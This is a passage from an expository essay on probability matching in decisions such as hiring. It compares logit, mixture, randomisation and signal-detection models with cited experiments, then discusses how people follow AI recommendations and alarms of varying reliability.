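Suppose people try to choose the better option but sometimes fail, and fail more often when the two options are close in value. Economists often describe this with a logit model. In the hiring game, hiring someone from a group with base rate p is right with probability p, and turning them away is right with probability 1 − p. The advantage of hiring is therefore 2p − 1, and the logit model gives the chance of hiring as

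1 / (1 + e^(−(a + s(2p − 1))))

The slope, s, measures how sensitive people are to the advantage. If s is zero, they ignore the base rate, and if s is very large, they almost always choose the better option. The intercept, a, measures a general leaning towards hiring if it is positive and against hiring if it is negative.

Over a middle range of base rates, this model can predict almost the same hiring rates as matching. With a slope of 2 and no bias toward hiring or rejecting, it gives hiring rates of 60%, 69% and 77% at base rates of 60%, 70% and 80%. The difference becomes obvious only near certainty, where it predicts that people will hire 88% of applicants who are sure to be good. An experiment that used only base rates between 30% and 70% would have to detect differences of about one percentage point to distinguish this model from matching.

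For the hiring game, a slope of about 3.9 and an intercept of about −0.37 give hiring rates of 97%, 60% and 24%. The negative intercept represents a slight reluctance to hire. With these values, people are equally likely to hire or turn away an applicant at a base rate of about 55%, as if hiring a bad applicant were about a fifth worse than turning away a good one. Without this reluctance, a slope of 3.8 gives 98%, 68% and 32%, which is too high for both Sales and Communications.

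Participants can't all have had the same slope and intercept, though. If they had, their individual hiring rates would have varied by only about 8 percentage points, but the published standard error implies about 12. Some participants must have been noisier or more reluctant than others.

Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, extends noisy choice to games between several people. In equilibrium, each player responds noisily to the others' noisy choices. A goalkeeper deciding which way to dive, for example, should allow for the kicker's mistakes as well as the kicker's best shot. In the hiring game, nobody affects anyone else's bonus, so the model reduces to the logit formula.

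Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024), in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, fitted the quantal response formula to a task in which the odds changed from one guess to the next. Their 400 participants saw fifteen face-down cards, each equally likely to be red or green. They turned over between five and fifteen, then guessed which colour was in the majority among all fifteen. They gained a point for a correct guess and lost one for a wrong guess. Participants had a budget of 100 cards per round, so looking at more cards meant making fewer guesses.

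The best guess is always the colour with more visible cards. When one colour was ahead, participants guessed the other 18.5% of the time, and only 8 of the 400 never did so. This rate changed little with practice, from 19.0% in the first round to 17.6% in the fourth. People guessed red more often the further red was ahead. On average, the rate at which they guessed red lay between that of the best strategy and the share of red among the visible cards, which Brookins and colleagues take as the prediction of matching. They consider the pattern consistent with random-choice models, and their estimate corresponds to a slope of 2.8 in the formula above.

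But the share of red cards is not the probability that red is in the majority. The table shows both for someone who has turned over five cards, along with the logit model's predictions. All the values are calculated from the rules of the game and the estimated slope.

| Visible cards | Share of red | Chance that red is the majority | Chance of guessing red (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 red, 2 green | 60% | 62% | 67% |
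| 4 red, 1 green | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| 5 red, 0 green | 100% | 95% | 92% |

Someone who matched the true chance would behave much like the noisy chooser, differing by five points or less. When more cards are visible, the share of red becomes a poor guide to the odds. With seven red cards and six green, the share is 54%, but red has a 75% chance of being in the majority. Some of the gap between people's guesses and the share of red may therefore come from people recognising that the odds were better than the share, which would still be consistent with matching.

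### Mixtures of strategies

A group containing both maximisers and matchers also produces hiring rates that rise with the base rate. In Communications, the maximisers hire nobody and the matchers hire 40%, so an overall rate of 24% requires 40% of the group to be maximisers. That group would hire 76% of Sales applicants (0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 60%), but the observed rate was 60%. If only 20% are maximisers, the predictions are 68% for Sales and 32% for Communications, each eight points too high. No proportion fits both roles, because any mix of maximisers and matchers predicts two rates that add up to 100%, and the control group's rates add up to 84%.

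Adding cautious people, who hire only applicants certain to be good, solves this problem. A group with 24% maximisers, 60% matchers and 16% cautious people would hire exactly 60% of Sales applicants and 24% of Communications applicants. Individual hiring rates would vary by 13 to 15 points, slightly more than they did in the experiment. The mixture in the previous section, with coin tossers instead of matchers, fits both averages equally well.

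One person can also combine strategies. In DiBerardino and Anderson's *Explaining Human Choices with Simple Vector Representations* (2025), 281 students played hide-and-seek on a computer against simulated children. Each room of a house displayed how often the child would hide there, as a percentage. For each player, the researchers found the weighted sum of maximising and matching that came closest to how often the player searched each room. For example, someone who searches a 70% room 85% of the time gets a weight of one half on each strategy.

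With two rooms, this method can describe anyone whose choices fall between matching and maximising, so a good fit shows very little. With five or seven rooms, most possible patterns of choice would fit badly, but the fits were still generally close. In the five-room game, DiBerardino and Anderson also replaced the displayed percentages with 250 other sets spread evenly over the possibilities, and all of them fitted the players' choices worse. The weights varied widely between players.

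These results suggest that people differ in how far they lean towards maximising, but not necessarily that they switch between two strategies. The researchers fitted each player's overall frequencies, so a player with equal weights may have alternated between matching and maximising or may have steadily overmatched. They also did not compare their model with noisy choice, although the two make different predictions when there are many rooms. In one game, the child hid in the five rooms 45%, 35%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the time. A player with equal weights would search the likeliest room 72.5% of the time and the next likeliest 17.5%. A noisy chooser who searched the likeliest room just as often would search the next one about 24% of the time and each of the others less than 2% (calculated from the logit formula).

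In another part of the game, players had to hide from the child. They tended to come closer to the best strategy when hiding than when searching. The researchers suggest this may be because being found feels worse than failing to find someone. This could help explain the hiring rates if people thought of Communications applicants mainly as bad hires to avoid. However, in the first experiment the difference between hiding and searching appeared with five rooms but not with two, and choosing whether to hire someone is more like the two-room game.

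### Randomising on purpose

People may also vary their choices because they want to. Suppose someone who hires a share q of a group cares about being right and also about variety, which is greatest when they hire half. If we measure variety by q(1 − q) and write k for how much they value it, they choose q to maximise

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) + kq(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q = 1/2 + (2p − 1)/(2k)

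When k is 1, this simplifies to q = p. A person with exactly this taste for variety would match at every base rate without intending to. Someone who valued variety less would overmatch.

If we measure variety by entropy instead, the same steps give the logit formula with a slope of 1/k. We then could not tell from hiring rates alone whether people were making errors or enjoying variety. Agranov and colleagues likewise point out that what quantal response models treat as noise may be deliberate mixing.

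Some people seem to mix their choices on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) told people that each question would be repeated, then asked them to choose between the same two lotteries three times in a row. Only one randomly selected decision in the whole experiment counted for payment. Even so, 71% of participants gave different answers to the same question at least once. Most of them said in a questionnaire afterwards that they had done this deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. When the researchers offered to settle the choice with a simulated coin flip for a small fee, 29% accepted at least once.

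Almost all of this mixing occurred in questions where neither lottery was clearly better. In the hiring game, hiring is clearly the better bet for a Sales applicant. The kind of model Agranov and Ortoleva use to explain their results also can't explain why people would turn such applicants away. In that model, people mix as a hedge because they are unsure how to value different sums of money. But they all prefer more money to less, so nobody would mix in a bet with a lower chance of winning the same prize.

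Yet Agranov and colleagues found plenty of mixing between bets of exactly that kind. They suggest that people avoid mixing only when one option is at least as good however things turn out. Hiring a Sales applicant doesn't meet that condition, because rejecting the applicant is better if they prove to be bad. To test whether people mixed because they expected the results of successive draws to even out, the researchers used a single draw to settle all twenty choices. People mixed about as much as before. Most theories of preference could not account for the results. Those that could assumed that people like mixing, and the researchers acknowledge that this does not explain why they like it.

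Rubinstein found that how much people mix their choices depends on the story attached to them, which a general taste for variety would not predict either. When students guessed the colours of five cards from the deck described in the first section, about 40% named the most likely colour every time. Other students chose which gate to watch with a camera on each of five days, given the same percentages for the gates a messenger might use. Of these students, 70% chose the most likely gate every day. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney ran an experiment designed to separate the possible causes of mixing. Stochastic choice accounted for most of it, and preferences for a mixture over the individual options in it accounted for only a small part.

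### Fitting the three hiring rates

The next table compares the models' hiring rates with those of the control group. The fits are illustrative calculations, not results from McLaughlin and Spiess. The last column shows each model's prediction for a new role in which 80% of applicants are good.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Engineering | Sales | Communications | New role (80% good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
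| Control group | | 95% | 60% | 24% | |
| Matching | 0 | 100% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 40% maximisers, 60% matchers | 1 | 100% | 76% | 24% | 88% |
| Logit | 1 | 98% | 68% | 32% | 91% |
| Logit with reluctance to hire | 2 | 97% | 60% | 24% | 88% |
| Maximisers, matchers and cautious people | 2 | 100% | 60% | 24% | 72% |
| Taste for variety with reluctance to hire | 2 | 100% | 60% | 24% | 96% |

The good fits in the last three rows are very little evidence for these models. Each model has two adjustable numbers, which is enough to reproduce the rates for Sales and Communications exactly. The Engineering rate hardly helps to choose between the models, because they all predict that people hire nearly everyone who is certain to be good. A few careless errors would account for the remaining 5%.

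The new role would be more informative, because the other roles would already have fixed the numbers in each model. The three models that fit Sales and Communications predict hiring rates of 72%, 88% and 96%. In a control group of 122 people, the standard error would be under four percentage points, so the experiment could probably rule out at least one of them. The 72% prediction assumes that cautious people would still hire nobody whose quality was in doubt. If they would hire at 80%, that model would predict 88%, the same as the logit.

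### Tests that separate the models

Changing the game in other ways would help more to tell the models apart than fitting more curves to the same averages. The table gives the models' predictions for four tests, using the versions that fit both Sales and Communications. Where a cell has two percentages, they are the hiring rates for Sales and Communications.

| Test | Matching | Noisy choice | Maximisers, matchers and cautious people | Taste for variety |
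|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each person's hires among ten Sales applicants | Around six | Around six if everyone is equally noisy | Clusters at ten, six and zero | Similar each time a person repeats the task |
| Double the bonus | 60%, 40% | 69%, 9% | 60%, 24% | 70%, 0% |
| Make a bad hire twice as costly | 60%, 40% | 24%, 3% | 36%, 24% | 24%, 0% |
| Show each person only one Sales applicant | Nearly all hire, if matching comes from an expected count | 60% hire | 84% hire, if matchers now hire | Nearly all hire, if they want variety across decisions |

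**Repeated identical cases.** The individual counts suggested in the previous section would reveal a mixed population, but they can't distinguish a matcher from a noisy chooser who happens to hire 60% of Sales applicants. That requires testing each person at several base rates. Agranov and colleagues did this by asking for twenty identical choices at each of six probabilities. They found that 52% of people mixed their choices in all four types of problem and 17% in none, which suggests that the differences between people aren't due to chance alone.

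When the better bet had a 55% chance of winning, those who mixed chose it an average of 11.6 times out of 20. When it had an 80% chance, they chose it an average of 15.5 times. These averages leave out anyone who chose the same bet 18 times or more. With the same exclusion, matchers would average about 11.0 and 15.4 (calculated from the binomial distribution), so the people who mixed were close to matching as a group.

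**Higher stakes.** If people make fewer errors when errors cost them more, a larger bonus should move noisy choosers towards maximising. The predictions in the table assume that doubling the bonus doubles both sensitivity to the odds and reluctance to hire. The evidence doesn't support that assumption. When Agranov and Ortoleva repeated one of their questions with stakes ten times higher, half of the participants still varied their answers, about the same share as before. Raising the prize in the cups task from 25 cents to a dollar also made little difference.

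Comparing experiments also suggests that people respond more to the odds than to the sums involved. Getting a guess right instead of wrong was worth an average of 75 cents in the noncompetitive version of the card task, where participants received $1.50 per point for one round in four. A correct hiring decision was worth only 8 cents on average. If sensitivity were proportional to money, the slope for the card task should have been about nine times as large as the slope for hiring, but the estimates are 2.8 for cards and 3.9 for hiring. The card players had to work out the odds for themselves, which may have made them noisier. Even so, if choices did not change with the stakes, that would not rule out noisy choice.

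**Unequal penalties.** Penalising a bad hire twice as heavily as a missed good applicant is a sharper test of matching. As the first section showed, the best decision is then to reject all Sales applicants, but a strict matcher would still hire 60% of them. A noisy chooser with the slope and reluctance fitted above would hire only 24%. In a mixed population of maximisers and matchers, only the matchers would still hire from Sales, so the overall rate would fall to 36%. This test can't separate noise from a taste for variety, because both predict a large fall.

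**One decision or many.** Someone who makes only one decision can't spread their choices or reproduce a count across applicants. If people turn Sales applicants away only to do one of those things, almost everyone should hire a Sales applicant when that is their only decision. If they turn them away by mistake, the hiring rate should still be about 60%.

Agranov and colleagues also had people make the twenty choices one at a time, and in another version make only a single choice. In the one-at-a-time version, participants learned after each choice whether it was the one that counted, so they knew that none of their earlier choices mattered. The share who mixed when one bet was better fell by more than 20 percentage points, to about 40%. In the single-choice version, almost everyone picked the better bet. That is hard to explain if errors are equally common in every decision. However, the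 single choices came last, after people had faced the same bets many times, so some may have learned to pick the better bet by then.

Rubinstein's results were less consistent. He told some students that only one of the five envelopes, already selected, could win them a prize. In a graduate class, 61% then guessed the most likely colour every time, but in an undergraduate class only 43% did, about the same as in the original version. The hiring game also paid for just one decision, but that rule alone evidently doesn't make everyone treat decisions separately. Some people randomise even when they have only one decision to make. When Rubinstein asked 56 students where they would wait for a friend who might use any of four gates, 28% said they would pick a gate at random in proportion to the stated percentages. But the question offered randomising as one of two answers, which may have encouraged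 them to choose it.

An experimenter could separate mistakes from a wish for variety by asking participants for one instruction covering all Sales applicants: hire everyone, hire no one, or hire a share of them at random. People who had only made occasional mistakes would mostly choose to hire everyone, while those who wanted variety would choose to hire a share at random, as some participants did when they paid for a coin flip.

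Another test is whether people change their minds. Rubinstein reports that, in his experience, people recognise their mistake once he explains it, and he regards diversifying in such problems as a systematic error. Agranov and colleagues found that some participants stopped mixing when they made the choices one at a time, and that the share who mixed stayed at about 40% when participants went back to making all twenty on one screen. Those who stopped probably had not wanted to mix, but those who continued may prefer it.

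## Base rates combined with evidence about the individual

Unlike the control participants in the hiring game, employers usually have some evidence about each applicant, such as an interview or a score from an algorithm. The relevant probability is then the posterior probability, the chance that an applicant is good given both the group's base rate and the evidence about that applicant.

### A screening test

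Write b for the base rate and e for the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability as

P(good | e) = b × P(e | good) / [b × P(e | good) + (1 − b) × P(e | bad)]

Suppose that 40% of applicants are good, and that good applicants pass a test 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 are good and 320 of those pass. The other 600 are bad and 120 of those pass. An applicant who passes therefore has a 73% chance (320/440) of being good, and one who fails has a 14% chance (80/560).

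McClelland (2013), in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, describes two ways to turn such a probability into a choice. A maximiser picks the answer with the higher posterior probability, and so hires all 440 applicants who pass and nobody who fails. A posterior matcher picks each answer with a frequency equal to its posterior probability, and so hires 73% of those who pass (320 people) and 14% of those who fail (80 people).

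That makes 400 hires, or exactly the base rate. The same thing happens with any test. Adding up over all possible results e,

hiring rate = Σ P(e) × P(good | e)

= Σ P(good and e) = P(good) = b

If the evidence is worthless, every applicant's posterior probability is the base rate, and the posterior matcher behaves like the matcher in the earlier sections. Perfect evidence makes every posterior probability 0 or 1, so the posterior matcher hires all the good applicants and no others.

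An employer can hire at close to the base rate without posterior matching. The maximiser in this example hires 44% of the group. If the base rate were 60%, the maximiser would still hire only those who pass, who would be 56% of the group. Hiring rates that follow base rates are therefore surprising only when employers know nothing about individuals, because good decisions based on a useful test produce nearly the same pattern. To detect posterior matching, we have to check whether an employer hires some applicants and rejects others when the evidence about them is the same.

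Employers can also give the base rate too little weight when they judge an individual, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. Neglect distorts an employer's estimate of how likely an applicant is to be good, and matching is a way of acting on that estimate, so an employer can do either, both or neither. The table gives calculated figures for all four combinations. Employers who neglect the base rate treat it as one half, so they believe an applicant is 80% likely to be good after a pass and 20% likely after a fail.

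| Employer | Hired (40% good) | Correct (40% good) | Hired (10% good) | Correct (10% good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises, uses the base rate | 44% | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| Maximises, ignores the base rate | 44% | 80% | 26% | 80% |
| Matches, uses the base rate | 40% | 69% | 10% | 85% |
| Matches, ignores the base rate | 46% | 68% | 36% | 68% |

When the base rate is 40%, ignoring it lowers the matcher's accuracy by about one percentage point and doesn't affect the maximiser's, because hiring applicants who pass is still the best policy. When the base rate is 10%, ignoring it makes both much less accurate. An applicant who passes is then only 31% likely to be good, so the best policy is to hire nobody, but an employer who ignores the base rate still relies on the test.

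### Matching with a cut-off

Most evidence varies in strength. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people detect faint sounds and lights, treats each case as a score drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves. The person judging the cases says "yes" to every score above some cut-off, called a criterion.

Suppose interview scores average 0 for bad applicants and 1 for good ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and that the base rate is again 40%. The best cut-off is the score at which an applicant is equally likely to be good or bad. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives a general formula for its position. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best cut-off lies above the midpoint between the two averages by

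ln((1 − b)/b) / d

where d is the distance between the averages in standard deviations. Here that is ln(1.5), or 0.41, so the employer should hire anyone who scores above 0.91. This means hiring 54% of the good applicants and 18% of the bad ones, or 32% of the group.

Criterion matching means setting the cut-off so that the overall share of "yes" answers equals the base rate. In this example, the cut-off drops to 0.68 and the employer hires the best-scoring 40%. The next table compares calculated results for this rule and others.

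| Rule | Hired | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off | 32% | 70.5% |
| Criterion matching | 40% | 70.1% |
| Cut-off at the midpoint, ignoring the base rate | 46% | 69.1% |
| Posterior matching | 40% | 61.6% |
| Hiring nobody | 0% | 60% |

Criterion matching and posterior matching produce the same hiring rate but differ greatly in accuracy. A criterion matcher always prefers a higher score to a lower one and loses less than half a percentage point of accuracy. Posterior matching, which involves a separate random choice about each applicant, loses nine points and is barely more accurate than rejecting everybody without an interview.

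Criterion matching is noticeably less accurate than using the best cut-off only when the evidence is weak. If the two averages are half a standard deviation apart, an employer using the best cut-off hires 20% of the group, and that share falls towards zero as the interview becomes worthless. A criterion matcher still hires 40%. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, an employer using the best cut-off hires 38%, so the two rules are hard to distinguish.

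### Where people put the cut-off

In 1970, Thomas and Legge proposed that people in detection experiments use criterion matching, at least when both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty. They doubted that people, especially inexperienced ones without feedback, know enough to work out the best cut-off. Criterion matching requires only the base rate and a rough count of past answers.

Dusoir (1975), in *Treatments of bias in detection and recognition models*, found Thomas and Legge's evidence for matching weak. Some of it came from three listeners who said "yes" about half the time when a sound was present on half the trials, but using the best cut-off would give the same result. More useful data came from two listeners who were tested at base rates from 10% to 90%. One gave quite different results in different sessions at the same base rate, and the other usually chose the likelier answer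 more often than matching requires. Thomas and Legge also extended their rule to unequal payoffs, but in an experiment Dusoir cites, all four participants adjusted to the payoffs less than the extended rule predicted.

Healy and Kubovy (1977), in *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision*, tested more people in a task that did not depend on how well they could hear or see. Participants saw a five-digit number representing a person's height in tenths of a millimetre and decided whether it belonged to a man or a woman. The heights came from two overlapping bell curves. Before each block of 40 trials, the computer told participants that half or a quarter of the heights were men's, and quizzed them to make sure they had noticed. They learned the right answer after every trial. Other participants did a memory task with the same structure, deciding whether they had seen a number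 before.

Healy and Kubovy measured the cut-off as how many times more likely a height had to be among men than among women before people answered "man". The best cut-off is 1 when 50% of the heights are men's and 3 when 25% are. The table also shows the cut-off that criterion matching predicts at 25%, calculated from how well people could tell men's and women's heights apart. At 50%, criterion matching predicts the best cut-off, 1.

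| Task | People, base rate 50% | People, base rate 25% | Criterion matching, 25% | Best, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heights, first experiment | 1.26 | 1.65 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Heights, less overlap | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Heights, more overlap | 1.04 | 1.23 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Memory, first experiment | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Memory, second experiment | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.4 | 3 |

When people used height to judge whether someone was a man or a woman, and 25% were men, their cut-offs were close to criterion matching and far from the best cut-off. The difference matters most when the height curves for men and women overlap heavily. In that case, the best policy was to say "man" on only about 1% of trials, but the average cut-off implies that people said it on about 28% (both percentages are calculated).

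The close fit may be partly a coincidence, as it may have been for Sales applicants in the hiring game. In two of the three height tasks, people were already somewhat reluctant to say "man" when the base rate was 50%, so they moved their cut-off less than criterion matching predicts.

Practice also changed the results. By the last block at each base rate, people judging the heights with less overlap had cut-offs of 1.12 and 1.88, slightly past criterion matching. In the memory task, the base rate made a difference only after about six blocks. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* tests three explanations for where people put the cut-off in memory tasks. The results favoured the idea that people place it between the strongest and weakest memories they expect to encounter, rather than matching.

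Payoffs can also test criterion matching, because a strict matcher would ignore them. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, recruited 319 people to judge which of two squares contained more dots. On some trials, participants learned that one side was three times as likely to be right. On others, a correct answer on one side earned three times as many points. Both should move the cut-off by the same amount. People's cut-offs were less extreme than optimal in both cases, but they moved further for the likelihoods than for the points. Criterion matching could help explain the difference, but not why people responded to the points at all.

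There is still no settled theory of how people choose a cut-off. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) describes both where people place it and how they update it as open questions.

### Posterior matching in perception

Researchers have looked for posterior matching mainly in seeing and hearing, where people combine evidence without deliberate arithmetic. In *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010) had 146 people sit in front of a screen that hid five loudspeakers. On most trials, a brief flash and a burst of noise occurred at the same time, in either the same place or different places. Participants used a cursor to show where each had come from.

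People can locate a flash much more precisely than a sound. If both came from one source, the flash is therefore a good guide to where the sound was, but if they came from separate sources, it should be ignored. Suppose the evidence makes separate sources 70% likely. A person could deal with the uncertainty in three ways:

- **Averaging** combines the two possible estimates of the sound's location, giving 70% of the weight to the one that assumes separate sources. This minimises the average squared error.
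- **Selecting** always uses the estimate that assumes separate sources, because they are likelier.
- **Matching** uses that estimate on 70% of such trials and the common-source estimate on the other 30%.

The researchers fitted all three models to each person's answers. For 110 people, one model fitted clearly better than the others.

| Best-fitting strategy | 110 people with a clear result | All 146 people |
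|---|---|---|
| Matching | 75% | 64% |
| Averaging | 16% | 18% |
| Selecting | 9% | 18% |

This is a much higher share of matchers than in the light game, but the matching is of a different kind, because people answered with locations and appeared to match the probability of a hidden cause. Wozny and colleagues also compared only three strategies. When they let the threshold for selecting differ from one half, matching was still the best fit for 72% of people, but the threshold stayed the same from trial to trial. Someone who selects with a threshold that varies between trials would sometimes choose the less likely cause and could look like a matcher, just as noisy choice can look like matching in hiring.

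Showing people the same evidence twice is a more direct test. A posterior matcher who would hire an applicant 73% of the time will sometimes hire that applicant on one occasion and not on the other. With accurate posteriors and no other source of randomness, a posterior matcher gives the same answer twice exactly as often as the answer is right, because the second answer and the truth are equally likely to be "yes". In the screening example, both figures are 69%. Under the same conditions, a maximiser would be right 80% of the time and would always give the same answer both times.

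Murray, Patel and Yee (2015) tested for posterior matching in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*. Three practised observers each did almost 10,000 trials, judging the order of a faint black spot and a faint white spot in visual noise. Some trials appeared twice, with identical noise. When the task was hard enough that observers were right less than 70% of the time, they repeated their answers more consistently than a posterior matcher could.

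Practice might have eliminated any matching, so the researchers also ran a shorter version with 22 inexperienced students. The students' results ruled out pure posterior matching but not posterior matching combined with other random errors.

Murray and colleagues suggest that posterior matching is more likely when people perceive the evidence clearly but it leaves the answer uncertain. They cite an experiment in which people heard tones easily but had to sort them into two categories that shared many frequencies. A test result in hiring is similar, because employers can read it easily but some bad applicants pass. Murray and colleagues' own experiment therefore doesn't rule out posterior matching by employers.

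### Lawyers, engineers and future HR managers

In the best-known experiment on base-rate neglect, participants estimated probabilities instead of making choices. In 1973, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told one group that some short personality sketches described people drawn from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five sketches and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. The average estimate was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

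The base rates should have made a much bigger difference. If a sketch justifies an estimate of 50% when there are 30 engineers, Bayes' rule gives about 84% for the same sketch when there are 70 (by calculation). When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man drawn at random, without a sketch, people used the base rates correctly, answering 30% in one group and 70% in the other. When a sketch contained nothing relevant to the man's profession, the base rate was still the only useful information people had, but both groups typically answered 50%.

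Jonathan Koehler (not the Koehler of the cups task) argued in a 1996 review that psychologists had drawn too strong a conclusion from such results. He found that base rates had some effect in most experiments, and that the size of the effect depended on how people received the information and how the task was set up. He also questioned whether Bayes' rule gives a clear standard outside the laboratory, where base rates may be unreliable and it may be unclear which group a person should be compared with. *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* (2017) describes the evidence similarly, noting that people often underuse base rates without entirely neglecting them, and that they are more sensitive to base rates learned from experience than to written summaries.

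In *Base Rate Neglect Bias*, Kovacevic and Manojlovic (2024) studied the question in personnel decisions, testing 65 master's students in human resource management at the University of Belgrade. In one task, the students read that employees who had finished more than ten activities in a month had a 70% chance of going on a team-building trip, and that Sara was one of them. They estimated the probability that Sara would go. Another version added that Sara was not very sociable, preferred to work alone and rarely took coffee breaks with colleagues.

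Each of these five situations appeared with and without a description, and with the base rate either in words or as a pie chart. The researchers counted an answer as biased if it departed from the base rate in the direction the description suggested.

| Base rate shown as | Biased answers without a description | Biased answers with a description |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 9% | 50% |
| Pie chart | 19% | 68% |

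The researchers had expected the pie chart to help, but it made answers more biased. They suggest that people may have skipped the chart and that counts might have worked better than percentages. They cite another study in which a display based on counts did reduce bias.

The descriptions have a large effect on people's answers, but those answers aren't necessarily mistaken. Someone who avoids colleagues probably is less likely to go on a team-building trip, so by Bayes' rule the answer should be below 70%. Kovacevic and Manojlovic acknowledge that using the extra information could be rational. Their measure also treats answers of 60% and 10% as equally biased. The experiment therefore shows that descriptions move people's answers away from the base rate, but not that people give the base rate too little weight. The lawyer and engineer experiment is better evidence of underweighting, because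 it varied the base rate while keeping the sketches the same.

Kovacevic and Manojlovic report that in a 2002 study of hiring by Whyte and Sue-Chan, interview scores influenced participants more than base rates did. This alone does not show that participants neglected the base rates, because an informative interview should sometimes count for more.

### Why a description changes the use of the base rate

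People copy a base rate when they know nothing else, and almost ignore it when they have a description. Attribute substitution can explain both mistakes. In the cups task, the base rate answers the easier question of how many greens to expect. When people read a sketch, the easier question is how much the man resembles a typical engineer. Kahneman and Tversky called this judging by representativeness. The number of engineers in the group doesn't affect the resemblance, so people leave it out of their answer. Without a sketch, they have nothing to compare with the stereotype, so they use the number.

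The size of the change can be put into a formula. On a scale of log odds, Bayes' rule adds the base rate and the evidence together:

log posterior odds = w × log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior odds are b/(1 − b), where b is the base rate, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the applicant is good than if not. The weight w on the prior odds is 1 under Bayes' rule and 0 if people ignore the base rate completely. In the lawyer and engineer experiment, w was 1 when people were given no sketch and about 0.12 when they were given one (calculated from the average estimates).

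If representativeness is the reason people underuse base rates, they should rely on them more when a description doesn't bring a stereotype to mind. Kovacevic and Manojlovic report that Argote and colleagues found this in 1990, with base rates affecting people's judgements more when the descriptions did not fit the popular image of the profession.

Healy and Kubovy point out, though, that information about the individual can't be the whole explanation. People judging heights had a precise number for every case and still moved their cut-off when the base rate changed. They moved it too little, perhaps because they underweighted the base rate. But criterion matching also produces too small a movement, even in someone who knows the base rate and uses it. An experimenter may not be able to tell which is responsible from the cut-offs alone, and so would also need to ask people how likely they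 think each case is.

The hiring game could test whether a description weakens the influence of the base rate if the experimenter added a short, irrelevant description of each Sales and Communications applicant. The descriptions would not change the posterior probabilities of 60% and 40%, so a posterior matcher who used the base rates would hire at those rates. If people instead treated the descriptions as Kahneman and Tversky's participants treated the uninformative sketch, they would think every applicant was about 50% likely to be good, and the matchers among them would hire about half of each group.

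## How people act on AI recommendations and automated alarms

A recommendation from an AI system is evidence about an individual case, much like the result of a screening test. But it is also a proposed decision, which a person can follow or reject. Matching can therefore also mean following an adviser as often as the adviser is right.

### Matching the reliability of advice

Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly on a share a of cases, and the person receiving the advice has no other information. A matcher follows the advice on a share a of cases and does the opposite on the rest. This is the light game again, with "the adviser is right" in place of green, so the matcher's accuracy is

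a² + (1 − a)²

When an adviser is right 80% of the time, someone who always follows the advice is right equally often, but a probability matcher, who follows it 80% of the time, is right only 68% of the time.

People who have other information can have good reasons to reject some advice. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues describe a widely accepted standard under which people should rely on an AI that is right 80% of the time in about 80% of cases, which is the matching rate. They object that people also need to know which recommendations to accept, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a person rejects 20 of every 100 recommendations. If those are exactly the 20 wrong ones, all 100 decisions are right. If the person picks the 20 at random, 68 decisions are right on average, and if all 20 were good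 recommendations, only 60 are right.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment with an AI that was right on 75% of trials, shows how poorly people can choose which advice to reject. Participants who received only the AI's overall advice were right 61.8% of the time, and those who received the most additional information were right 66.9% of the time. All of them would have done better by always following the AI. Someone who matched probabilities with no other information would be right 62.5% of the time, but participants also had their own judgement, so the 61.8% figure doesn't show that they were matching. When they overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one. If they had chosen at random which advice to override, an added error would have been three times as likely as a correction (calculated from the AI's accuracy). The additional information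 made people follow the AI more often, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

### Alarms that are sometimes false

The strongest evidence that people match the reliability of a warning comes from Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They studied the "cry-wolf effect", in which people respond less to alarms that have often been false. Their 138 students worked on a demanding task that required thought and coordination while visual and auditory alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at a rate that matched the share of true alarms, and about 10% responded in an all-or-none way.

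That is far more matching than in the light game, where only about a quarter to a third of people given two options made choices compatible with matching. However, someone who guesses wrong about a light only misses the reward for a right guess, while every response to an alarm interrupted the students' main task. The interruptions were probably more disruptive at some moments than at others, which gave students a good reason to respond to some alarms and ignore others equally likely to be true.

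Such a student could even match exactly without meaning to. Suppose the loss from an interruption is equally likely to be anything between zero and the full value of catching a true alarm. The student does best by responding whenever the loss is less than that value multiplied by the chance that the alarm is true. With 25% true alarms, this happens a quarter of the time, and with 75%, three quarters of the time, so the best response rate equals the share of true alarms. The real losses may not have been spread this evenly, but any spread would tend to make response rates rise with reliability.

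The alarms also came in three levels of urgency, from green to red, and the higher levels had more urgent sounds. Students who ignored only the less urgent alarms would also have responded to some alarms and not others. A version of the study with equally urgent alarms and no other task would show how much of the matching remains.

### Combining an aid's judgement with one's own

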